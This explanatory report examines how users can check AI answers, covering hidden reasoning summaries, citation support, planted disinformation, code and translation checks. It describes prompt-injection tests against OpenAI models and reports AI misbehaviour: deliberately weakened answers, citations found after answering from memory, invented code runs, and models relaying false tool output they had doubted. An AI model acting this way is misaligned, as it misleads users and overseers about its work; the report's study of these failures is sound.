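The critics learned about this policy from Anthropic's own disclosure in the system card, whereas Grok's users observed the behavior of xAI's model themselves. A deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary poor one, so without that disclosure, affected users would have had little sign of the policy. The small share of traffic affected doesn't fully answer the objection, because researchers who know that a model may secretly hold back have reason to doubt every disappointing answer it gives them in that field.

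ChatGPT can also switch models automatically for safety. OpenAI mentioned this in one sentence of its September 2026 release notes and did not describe what users see when it happens.

### Summaries between tool calls

A model that uses several tools often writes short comments along the way. In the France example, it might write after its search: "One source gives 68 million for 2024 and another gives 69 million for 2026. I'll use the newer figure." The user can see from this comment that the sources disagreed.

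With Fable 5, users might never see the text between tool calls as the model wrote it. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to Claude, describes how the server summarizes this text and includes the summary in the model's reasoning. The default setting returns reasoning as an empty block, so an app that keeps the default has no summary to display. Customers can't turn the summarizing off, but it starts only after the first tool result in a conversation. The server never changes the final answer and leaves some short comments as they are.

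A summary such as "Found the population figure" would be accurate but omit the disagreement. The user would still see the final answer, 10.35 million, word for word, but if it didn't mention the older figure, they would have no reason to look for it.

Matrix's *Fable 5 as an agent*, a post by developers who build with the model, reported a small test in which Fable 5 wrote four short stories, each followed by a trivial tool call. Two stories arrived intact and two only as summaries. Four stories can't establish a rate, but they show that a summary can replace a whole reply, not just a passing remark. The developers complained mainly about the effect on people who talk to a model while it works. If someone asks in the middle of a task why the model chose a particular source, the reply comes between tool calls and may arrive as a summary. In ordinary chat, most replies end the model's turn,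 so fewer are at risk.

The developers also complained that they could find the feature only in Amazon's documentation. Anthropic's guide now describes what appears to be the same mechanism, under the name "progress updates". A setting still in testing lets apps display these updates while keeping the reasoning hidden, but the displayed updates are summaries. When the conversation continues, the model gets back the full text it wrote, so the user and the model may be discussing different versions of the same update.

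### Reasons for showing less

Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving out the reasoning is speed, because the answer can start to appear sooner. Developers still pay for the full reasoning. The company also says summaries help prevent misuse. Competitors could use a model's detailed reasoning to train their own models, and Anthropic's classifiers treat attempts to extract it as a form of copying.

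The argument for hiding safeguards is that visible ones are easier to defeat. If a notice appears each time a request triggers a classifier, an attacker can reword the request until the notice stops. Anthropic used this argument to explain its hidden limits on AI research, as Willison reported. Visible safeguards have to withstand such probing, which takes time to get right, while hidden ones can be narrower and affect fewer innocent requests. Anthropic still concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Making the safeguards visible also had a drawback, since users might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers, its spokesperson told Goldman.

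Hiding tool calls can also keep answers short and protect privacy. Few people would read 64 links under a one-word answer, and a complete record of a shared conversation could expose private files or passwords. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, leaves tool calls out of shared conversations. Anyone who opens the link gets a tidier page but can't confirm that the model ran the tests it reports.

Most of these reasons apply to the model's reasoning or to copies meant for other people, so they are weaker grounds for hiding the basic tool record from the person who asked the question. A query is a few words long, so showing it would hardly delay an answer, and it reveals much less about how a model works than pages of reasoning would. A product could keep queries and retrieved pages behind a button for the few users who want them. Only a few people examined Grok's searches in July 2025, but xAI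 changed the product for everyone.

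## Do cited sources let a reader check the answer?

A reader can check an answer against the pages it cites only if the model searched for sources. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a search tool but used it for only 50.3% of 380 requests. The answers it wrote without searching had no citations.

Suppose a model writes that France has 69 million people, so 15% is about 10.35 million, and links to a statistics page. A reader could ask three questions about the link:

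1. Does the page exist? Clicking the link answers this.
2. Does the page support the sentence? This is citation support, and to check it the reader has to find the figure of 69 million on the page.
3. Did the answer come from the page? Reading the page can't settle this, because it looks the same whether the model took the figure from it or from memory.

Even a page that passes all three tests can be wrong.

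### Invented references

A model that answers from memory generates titles and web addresses the same way it generates the rest of its text, so some of them may not exist. This probably explains many of the 39% of citations that GPT-5 got wrong without internet access in the test described earlier. A search tool supplies real addresses, which the model only has to copy.

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on 203 exam questions for orthopedic surgeons, then checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and 44 of the 159 right ones. It found fabricated or misrepresented references in 22 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones. If the right answers it checked were typical of all 159, about 23% of all answers had a bad reference, and nearly half of those were wrong, compared with about 14% of the rest. A reader who finds a bad reference therefore has good reason to doubt the answer.

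Longer reasoning may help. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports the effect in its title.

### One claim in nine

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu et al., 2023) reports an early measurement of citation support, based on people's ratings of answers from products such as Bing Chat. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

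*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is a much larger study of a current product. The researchers entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model then split each overview into single factual claims and compared every claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited, which produced 98,020 verdicts.

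| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Support in looser terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the source described a loop around it) |
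| Conflicting statements | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one source gave 2023) |

The last three rows add up to the study's main result, that 11.0% of claims lacked support. Popular Science reported this as 11% of "results", but the figure is a rate per claim, and an overview contains many claims. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks support is

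1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69, or about 69%.

The average overview made 13 claims, and the same calculation gives a 78% chance that at least one would be unsupported. The actual share of overviews with an unsupported claim was 58%, partly because some overviews were much shorter than others. Unsupported claims also tend to occur together. Overviews that had any averaged 2.5, compared with the 1.8 expected if errors were independent. A reader who finds one claim missing from the cited pages therefore has reason to check the others more carefully.

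The 11% could be too high. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on social media and video sites, although YouTube was the site that Google cited most. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed between when Google wrote the overview and when the researchers saved the page.

In another respect the test was lenient, because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas a reader will probably open only the link beside the sentence. Two people reviewed 100 of the automated verdicts and disagreed with two, both of which were too lenient.

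### The same product, far less support

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of realistic health conversations (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They used HallOumi, a small model trained for the purpose, to compare statements in the answers with the pages cited for them. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported. It was stricter than human reviewers, and after correcting for this the researchers estimated that 56.7% were supported, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Of all statements, 20.8% made a factual claim without a citation.

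In one overview, Google told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake. None of the cited pages contained that instruction.

Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims in the same product. Their health sample included only 74 overviews and came from trending searches, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words. But harder questions explain little of the gap, because support fell only from 52.2% on the simplest HealthBench questions to 46.3% on the most complex.

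The methods probably matter more. Agnoli and colleagues checked statements that had citations of their own, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in the overview. A statement may also contain several facts, and it can fail because the source lacks one of them. The judges differed too. On a sample of 100 statements, people found support for 67% and HallOumi for 54%. Clicking the link next to a piece of health advice is closer to Agnoli's stricter test, so readers should expect the page not to support the advice more often than one time in nine.

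### Faults in news answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a project of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists rated more than 3,000 answers, judging each as a whole instead of claim by claim. According to the EBU, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies.

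The 31% is an average across four products with very different rates. The EBU and BBC reported that Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while the other three products were all below 25%. If each product gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 11% for Google's overviews. An answer with ten claims can have a fault in any of them, but the journalists counted only faults they considered significant. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in February 2025 to 37% in the later study, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals.

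Such problems appear to persist. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) described a test in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error.

Readers also can't judge an answer by whether it has citations. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models about the day's BBC news and told them to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right. Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but got 93.7% right.

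### Citations added after the answer

A chat model asked for the capital of Germany may reply "Berlin" and link to a page that confirms it, even though it didn't need the page to answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also influenced what the model wrote. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then finds a page to match. Some systems are designed to work this way, writing the answer first and then searching for supporting pages.

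If a reliable page states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the reader has good reason to accept that answer, regardless of where the model got it.

The objection is weaker when sources disagree. Suppose a model's memory contains an old figure of 68 million for the population of France, and its search finds one page that gives 68 million for 2024 and another that gives 69 million for 2026. If the model writes 68 million from memory and then looks for a match, it will cite the older page. The page supports the sentence, so the reader's check succeeds, but only because the model chose the page to fit an answer it already had.

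In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) devised a way to tell whether a model took its answer from retrieved passages or from memory. They gave a model a question and some passages and found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They then replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had used its memory.

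Among five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, the share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, and it was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models tested, 89% to 100% of claims from memory still had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues then tried a standard automated check, which estimates whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at picking out the claims that came from memory, even though the altered passages contradicted them. A more careful checker might detect the contradiction, but even a perfect one would fail with the original passages, because they agree with the answer.

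The measured rates depend on how implausible the false value was. A mid-sized Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the date in the source was off by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when it was off by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a wildly wrong date is reasonable, so the test partly measures how readily a model accepts what it reads. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the altered value but objected that the source seemed wrong. These models are also far smaller than those in chat products. Larger models store more facts, so they have more opportunity to answer from memory, but nobody has shown that the upward trend continues at that scale.

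The rate of unfaithful citations varies widely across other tests. Wallat and colleagues found up to 57%, while Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search models trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, as Search-R1 was, and found no improvement. This is unsurprising, because training that rewards only the final answer gives the model no incentive to cite the page it used.

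Asking the model where its answer came from helps only a little. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether a model could recognize when a passage had influenced its answer. The model credited the passage in 98% of cases where it had mattered, but also in 65% of cases where it hadn't. Special training reduced the 65% to between 21% and 38%, but it also made the model credit fewer of the passages that had mattered.

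Google's overviews may also rely on the model's memory more than their links suggest. When Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against criteria written by physicians, those better supported by their citations were no more accurate. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. The model may have written the answers first and found pages afterwards, or the pages it used may have been outdated or incomplete. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

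### How reliable the cited pages are

Even if a page supports the sentence that cites it, the reader still has to decide whether to trust the page. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) examined the credibility of cited sites in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They used 100 claims on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, most of them from debunked rumors. With web search always on, they put each claim to the assistants three ways as someone checking it and three ways as someone who believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a database of media credibility.

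| Product or model | Rated sources judged credible | Rated sources judged not credible | Conversations citing disinformation | Claims that cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |

Of GPT-5's cited sources that had a rating, 71.4% were rated high, 2% were rated low, and about 27% fell in between. These are shares of sources, so they don't measure how many answers were wrong. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so although few were rated low, 15% of its conversations cited at least one disinformation site.

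GPT-5 switched itself to a slower reasoning mode in 58 of its 600 conversations, and 85.8% of the rated sources in those conversations were credible. The questions that triggered the switch may have had better sources available, so we can't attribute that result entirely to the reasoning.

GPT-5 came last of the four on credible sources but had the highest score in *SourceBench* (2026), which found that it chose pages from authoritative organizations and authors. The two tests used different questions and standards, and rumors are a hard case because unreliable sites write about them so much.

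Whether Google's overviews use better sources than ordinary search depends on which results the user would otherwise have read. Xu and colleagues scored sites for credibility from 0 to 1. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all results on the first page, but the top result scored higher than the overview's sources, 0.78 to 0.74. Agnoli and colleagues also found that the top five results for health questions met more standards of good sourcing than the pages cited in the overviews. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely unrelated to how well they supported its claims.

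Language models wrote some of the pages that chatbots cite. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looked for such pages among the citations of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot. It classed all 62 pages from one site, iere.org, as highly likely to be AI-generated, along with 30 of 78 from the Times of India. Programs that detect AI-written text make mistakes, and such text can be accurate. Still, a reader who checks a chatbot's answer against one of these pages may be comparing one model's unsupported claim with another's.

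### Falsehoods planted for models to find

A model that answers from memory is hard for an outsider to influence quickly, because its training is over. When the model searches, anyone who can get a page into the results can add to the text it reads, without access to the chat product or the user.

In 2025, McKenzie Sadeghi and Isis Blachez reported that a Moscow-based network of supposed news sites had gotten its false stories into Western AI tools. Vykopal and colleagues then found about 130 citations of disinformation sources in the answers they examined about the war in Ukraine. Roughly three quarters of these citations were to outlets tied to Russian propaganda, such as News Pravda.

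An answer may cite such a site only to refute a false report, so the researchers also measured what share of the models' own claims relied on low-credibility pages. For claims about the war, the share was 3.2% for GPT-4o, 1.6% for GPT-5 and 0.3% for Perplexity.

Checking that a cited page supports the answer won't reveal a planted falsehood, because the page does say what the answer says. The reader has to recognize the site or compare it with an independent one, and many readers never open the page.

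### Instructions planted for models to follow

Outsiders can also plant instructions in a web page or file to make a model that reads it do something its user didn't ask for. This is called prompt injection. In a chat, it might lead the model to recommend a particular product. A model with access to email or payments could do much more damage.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran 1,810 prompt injections against OpenAI's models and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. OpenAI reports estimates of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 2.1% against Sol and 0.6% against Astra. The true averages are probably higher, because repeated attempts add little in scenarios where the first one usually works.

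OpenAI's own test found a roughly eighteenfold reduction in successful attacks, compared with about threefold in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded with 3.77% of planted instructions against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. But OpenAI had used the same approach to train Astra, so Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

Both tests measure what happens after a model encounters an attack. Their results don't give the probability of a breach in real use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* noted of the earlier results. That probability also depends on how often a model reads a page containing an attack. Gray Swan's scenarios involved coding, using tools and operating a computer, where a successful attack could steal data or move money. A chat model that only searches and writes an answer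 has fewer ways to do harm, and these results don't show how often a planted instruction would change its answer.

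## Can a user check an answer that rests on code or on a translation?

After a web search, a user can open the pages the model found. After a calculation, the user has only the program and its output, and many users can't read programs. A translation gives the user even less to check, because it usually involves no tool call and a reader who doesn't know the other language can't compare the two texts.

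### What a successful run establishes

When the tool record shows that a program ran, the user knows that this program produced this output from these data. Without the record, the user can't know whether any program ran, because models sometimes invent code runs. A successful run practically rules out arithmetic errors, but it doesn't show that the program calculated what the user asked for, used the right data or handled unusual entries sensibly. In the France example, the interpreter can't detect that the population figure is out of date.

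Missing values often cause problems. Suppose the owner of an online shop uploads a spreadsheet of five orders and asks how long deliveries take on average. Three orders arrived after 2, 3 and 4 days. The other two have been on the way for 10 days, so their delivery-time cells are blank.

| How the program treats the two missing values | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Skips them | (2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 3 | 3.0 days |
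| Counts them as 0 | (2 + 3 + 4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 | 1.8 days |
| Reads a "no date yet" code of −1 as a number | (2 + 3 + 4 − 1 − 1) ÷ 5 | 1.4 days |
| Counts the days waited so far | (2 + 3 + 4 + 10 + 10) ÷ 5 | 5.8 days |

All four programs run without an error message. The first uses the default behavior of common data software and correctly calculates how long the orders that have arrived took, which is not what was asked. Even 5.8 days is a minimum, because two orders are still on the way. An owner who reads "3 days" has no reason to suspect any of this.

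A similar mistake reversed a result in *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had eight open models prepare data from a long-running survey of young people in England and compared the results with data prepared by experienced researchers. One of the weaker models, Ministral 3 14B, labeled a set of missing incomes 1 instead of −1. Its scripts ran without warnings and the data looked normal. But the mistake changed the estimated income gap at age 32 between people who had been in paid work at 19 and everyone else from −£38.64 to +£10.60. The researchers found it only by comparing every cell with the correct data. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced data that gave the right result in all six of their test analyses. Using a better model therefore helps, but a user could not have told from the output which model had made the mistake.

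### Programs that run and still go wrong

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counted such errors for DS-STAR, a system in which a language model writes data-analysis programs and repeatedly checks its own work. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks. On 405 of those, or 38% of all tasks, it reported no failure and returned a wrong result that looked normal. One of these tasks was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The program paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

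These tasks are harder than most questions about a spreadsheet, so 38% is not an estimate for everyday chat. The kinds of error are more informative than the rate. Yan and colleagues built software that checks each step against the data before it runs. If a program selects rows where the country is "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the software rejects the step and lists the values it found. The system reduced silent errors from 405 to 289. Faulty transformations of the data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but the most common fault, choosing the wrong data or the wrong scope, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. It is much harder for software to detect that the user meant a different column than to detect that a value isn't in the chosen one.

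A correct answer can also come from a wrong program. If a query fails to exclude trial customers, it may still return the right best-selling region until the data change. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write database queries for 100 questions. It got 20 right, but 11 of those 20 came from queries that failed a check of whether they performed the intended operations. The problem is real, but the 11 out of 20 figure is uncertain because the check was rough. It also passed 30 queries that gave wrong answers, and it could presumably reject a valid query that differed from the reference.

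Dutta and Moharir also had the model summarize its intended operations in plain language before it wrote each query. In this version, 83 queries ran, but only 67 of the 100 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. A user who can't read the code and relies on the explanation may therefore be reading about a different calculation from the one the code performs.

### What happens to the reasoning

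For many mathematical problems, running code is useful but not enough to prove the answer. A program that tests the formula n² + n + 41 for every whole number n from 0 to 39 gets a prime each time, but at n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A model that ran only the first forty tests and told the user that the formula always gives a prime would be wrong, even though every calculation was correct.

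Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (*From Proof to Program*, 2025) studied how access to a code interpreter affects a model's reasoning on problems like this. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model had judged Python helpful but insufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without the interpreter. To assess the reasoning separately from the result, they compared it only where the final answers were correct. The table gives averages over the seven models.

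| Measure | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution that were missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Solution that GPT-5, as judge, preferred | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Soundness of individual steps, scored by another model | 76.7% | 71.1% |

With the interpreter, the models were right more often but justified their answers less well, which the researchers call tool-induced myopia. They made fewer arithmetic errors but more logical errors, such as treating a search through examples as a proof. The gap between the two versions generally widened with more tool calls.

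The effect varied widely between models. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 45.1% to 64.4% with the interpreter, while that of GPT-4.1-mini fell by 1.3 percentage points. Contrary to the general pattern, the judge preferred the solutions that o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 wrote with the interpreter. The measure of missing steps can also penalize a valid solution that takes a different route. When the researchers read the solutions that scored worst on their measures, they found the problem in 54.3% of them, so the automatic measures were often wrong even for these solutions.

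They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results only as helpful hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge then preferred the new solutions to the ordinary interpreter solutions 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% the model scored without an interpreter. The second trained the model further on pairs of solutions with the same results, where one reached the answer by reasoning and the other relied on the program's output. The judge preferred the resulting solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%. The score for individual steps still dropped, from 85.9% to 83.3%.

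The interpreter is still useful despite these problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model lost access to the interpreter partway through a series of increasingly difficult problems. The model kept its earlier programs and had up to three chances to revise its answer, but this was little help, so the gains had come from running code. Whether myopia matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs a number is usually better off with the interpreter, but a student who copies the accompanying explanation may end up with one that doesn't prove the answer.

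### Confidence after a search and after a program

A user who can't check the work might judge an answer by how sure the model sounds. Search and code affect that confidence in opposite ways, at least in the small model that Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. They had Qwen2.5-3B state its confidence in each answer under three conditions: with no tool, with a tool it had only been told about, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. They averaged its confidence over the questions it got wrong under all three.

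| Question set | Tool | No tool | Told about the tool | Trained with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

All these answers were wrong, so an ideal model would have shown low confidence in every one. Search made the model more overconfident and code made it less so, but even at its best with code, the model was still 86.8% sure of its wrong answers.

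Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something. The model may then treat having searched as a reason to be sure, even if the pages don't answer the question. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. If it is right, code restrains the model's confidence least for the errors described above, where the program runs without an error message.

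Their remedy was a training reward that depends on the stated confidence q, a number from 0 to 1:

- for a correct answer, 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- for a wrong answer, −β₂q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much stated confidence affects the reward. If both are 1, a wrong answer reduces the reward by 0.81 at 90% confidence and by 0.01 at 10%. When the two constants are equal, a model with a chance p of being right gets the highest average reward by stating p as its confidence. A correct answer always receives at least 1, and a wrong one never receives more than 0. An earlier reward did not separate correct and wrong answers this way, and a model could avoid penalties by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Under that reward, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

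With the new reward, the average gap between the small model's confidence and its accuracy on unfamiliar factual questions shrank from 61 percentage points to 19, and accuracy rose slightly. Calibration also improved for models using code, although they remained badly overconfident on the hardest mathematics. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the models in chat products.

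*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of larger models, reports similar results. The researchers secretly altered what tools returned to 14 models. In search results, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In program output, they changed every number by a factor of up to two and sometimes reversed its sign. The models passed on the false answer 68.0% of the time for search and 35.5% for code. On questions they could answer correctly without a tool, the rates were 56.4% and 33.5%.

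The averages for code combine very different results. Muse Glimmer-30B abandoned 4.7% of its correct answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash 7.1%, but four GPT models abandoned between 49% and 60%. Some models questioned the altered result in their reasoning, and even stated the right one, but still gave the user the false figure, rarely with a warning. A real interpreter doesn't falsify its output, but if a program uses the wrong formula, the model receives a wrong number in the same form.

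Yang and colleagues also set tasks like the France example, in which a model has to look up a fact and then calculate with it. When the tools returned correct results, six models got more than 98% of the answers right. When the lookup and the calculation both returned false results, they got 20% to 26% right.

### Who can check a program

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked whether people who can't program could find flaws in an analysis by reading a plain-language account of what the code did. Their participants worked in marketing or sales and judged eight analyses of a television company's sales. The conditions favored the participants because every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, the researchers had corrected the accounts to match the code, and those who found the most flaws earned a bonus.

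The first ten participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. For instance, when asked how to maximize sales, the AI left out the option of spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and nobody objected.

In one task, the number of people who noticed the AI's mistake varied with the layout of its account. The AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Five of the ten who read ordinary paragraphs noticed this, as did eight of nine in a second group who read the account in steps. Only four of nine noticed when the researchers added alternative methods to each step. The alternatives seemed to help on other tasks, though, and with groups this small the differences may be due to chance.

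Data professionals don't always read the code either. Of 18 visualization practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026), eight looked for visible errors, five spot-checked individual values, five compared summary statistics with the original data, and two looked through the code. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and Althoff (2023) found that the way 22 analysts checked AI-written analyses reflected their backgrounds in programming and analysis.

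Simple checks can still work. The shop owner can ask how many orders went into the average without knowing Python, and the answer "three" would expose the problem if it came from the program's output rather than the model's description of it. Asking for the smallest and largest values would reveal a −1. But the owner has to think to ask, and these checks won't reveal that the program used last year's file.

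### Reading a translation without knowing the language

A translation mistake that is obvious in one direction may be invisible in the other. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors read Spanish messages, each with an English translation, from a fictional woman who had lost something in the museum. They then chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a decorated floor. This was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which matched a wall of sticky notes.

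Visitors with good Spanish noticed the errors. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes of meaning. Those with none didn't reliably notice even the awkward English, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument, which can be spotted without knowing Spanish. Visitors with little or no Spanish also chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Many of them relied on the translation because they couldn't assess it and had no other information, not because they assumed it was right. This suggests that a general warning about errors wouldn't have helped them much.

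Showing users the original next to the translation isn't enough for them to check it. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people an original text beside either an easy-to-read translation or one that kept more of the content, and asked them to rate the translation. The more faithful version was rated higher for simple stories. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, where readers would most need help, there was no reliable difference, so losing content didn't reliably lower a translation's rating.

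### Back-translation, scores and questions

Someone who writes in their own language and sends a translation can also have it translated back and compare the result with what they wrote. Back-translation can miss errors, though, because two mistakes can cancel out. The French word "billion" means a million million, a thousand times the modern English billion. If a system wrongly translates "one billion euros" as "un billion d'euros", translating it back may well produce "one billion euros" again. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes early work that found the same problem with the idiom "tit for tat", which came back perfect after a bad translation.

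Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other aids. Seventy-three English speakers with little or no Spanish read 20 pieces of COVID-19 advice with Spanish translations, half of them good and half containing planted errors that made them unsafe to share. The participants decided whether each could go to a Spanish-speaking neighbor or needed a bilingual person to review it first. Then they saw one of the four aids and decided again:

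- Error highlights marked suspect words in the Spanish text, using a program that estimates translation quality.
- An explanation from a language model assessed the translation in a few sentences.
- A back-translation gave the Spanish text in English.
- A question table listed questions about the original, with one answer taken from the original and one from the back-translation.

| Aid | Right final decision | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
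|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. All the aids except the highlights improved decisions significantly. The highlights marked Spanish words that participants couldn't read, so it makes sense that they helped least. The explanations turned more right decisions into wrong ones than any other aid did, yet participants found them as helpful as the question table. The table scored highest, but its lead over plain back-translation could be due to chance.

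Suppose the original says to take two tablets every eight hours. For the question "How often should you take the tablets?", the reader compares "every eight hours" with the answer from the back-translation, which is easier than comparing two long paragraphs. The table follows *AskQE* (2025), a method designed for people who know only the language of the original. But because the second answer comes from a back-translation, the table would also miss the error with the French "billion".

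Even with help, most groups judged good translations more accurately than bad ones, although the purpose of a check is to catch the bad ones. An automatic version has similar limits. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used back-translation to rank 3,000 English translations of Pali, an ancient Indian language, by how likely they were to be wrong. Reviewers who read the worst-ranked fifth, or 600 passages, would have found 139 major errors, 67.1% of the total. They would have found 147 if the passages had been ranked by a score that needed no back-translation.

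Other results are mixed. *INVAR-Agri* also describes an earlier experiment with physicians, in which back-translation exposed a critical error in medication instructions more often than a quality score did. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021) found that back-translation made people more confident in their translations but didn't improve them. Back-translation is worth using when a bilingual person isn't available, but if it shows no errors, that shouldn't reassure the user very much.

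### Searching in one language and answering in another

A chat model can also translate without being asked. Someone who asks in Korean about the population of France may get a Korean answer based on an English page. If they don't know English, they can open the cited page but can't tell whether it supports the answer.

This probably happens often, because search components tend to favor English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) found that a retrieval program, which selects documents for a model to read, favored English documents across many question languages. *MLAIRE* (2026) found that models answering non-English questions gave fewer correct answers, and were less likely to answer in the user's language, when given a passage in English than when given the same passage in the language of the question.

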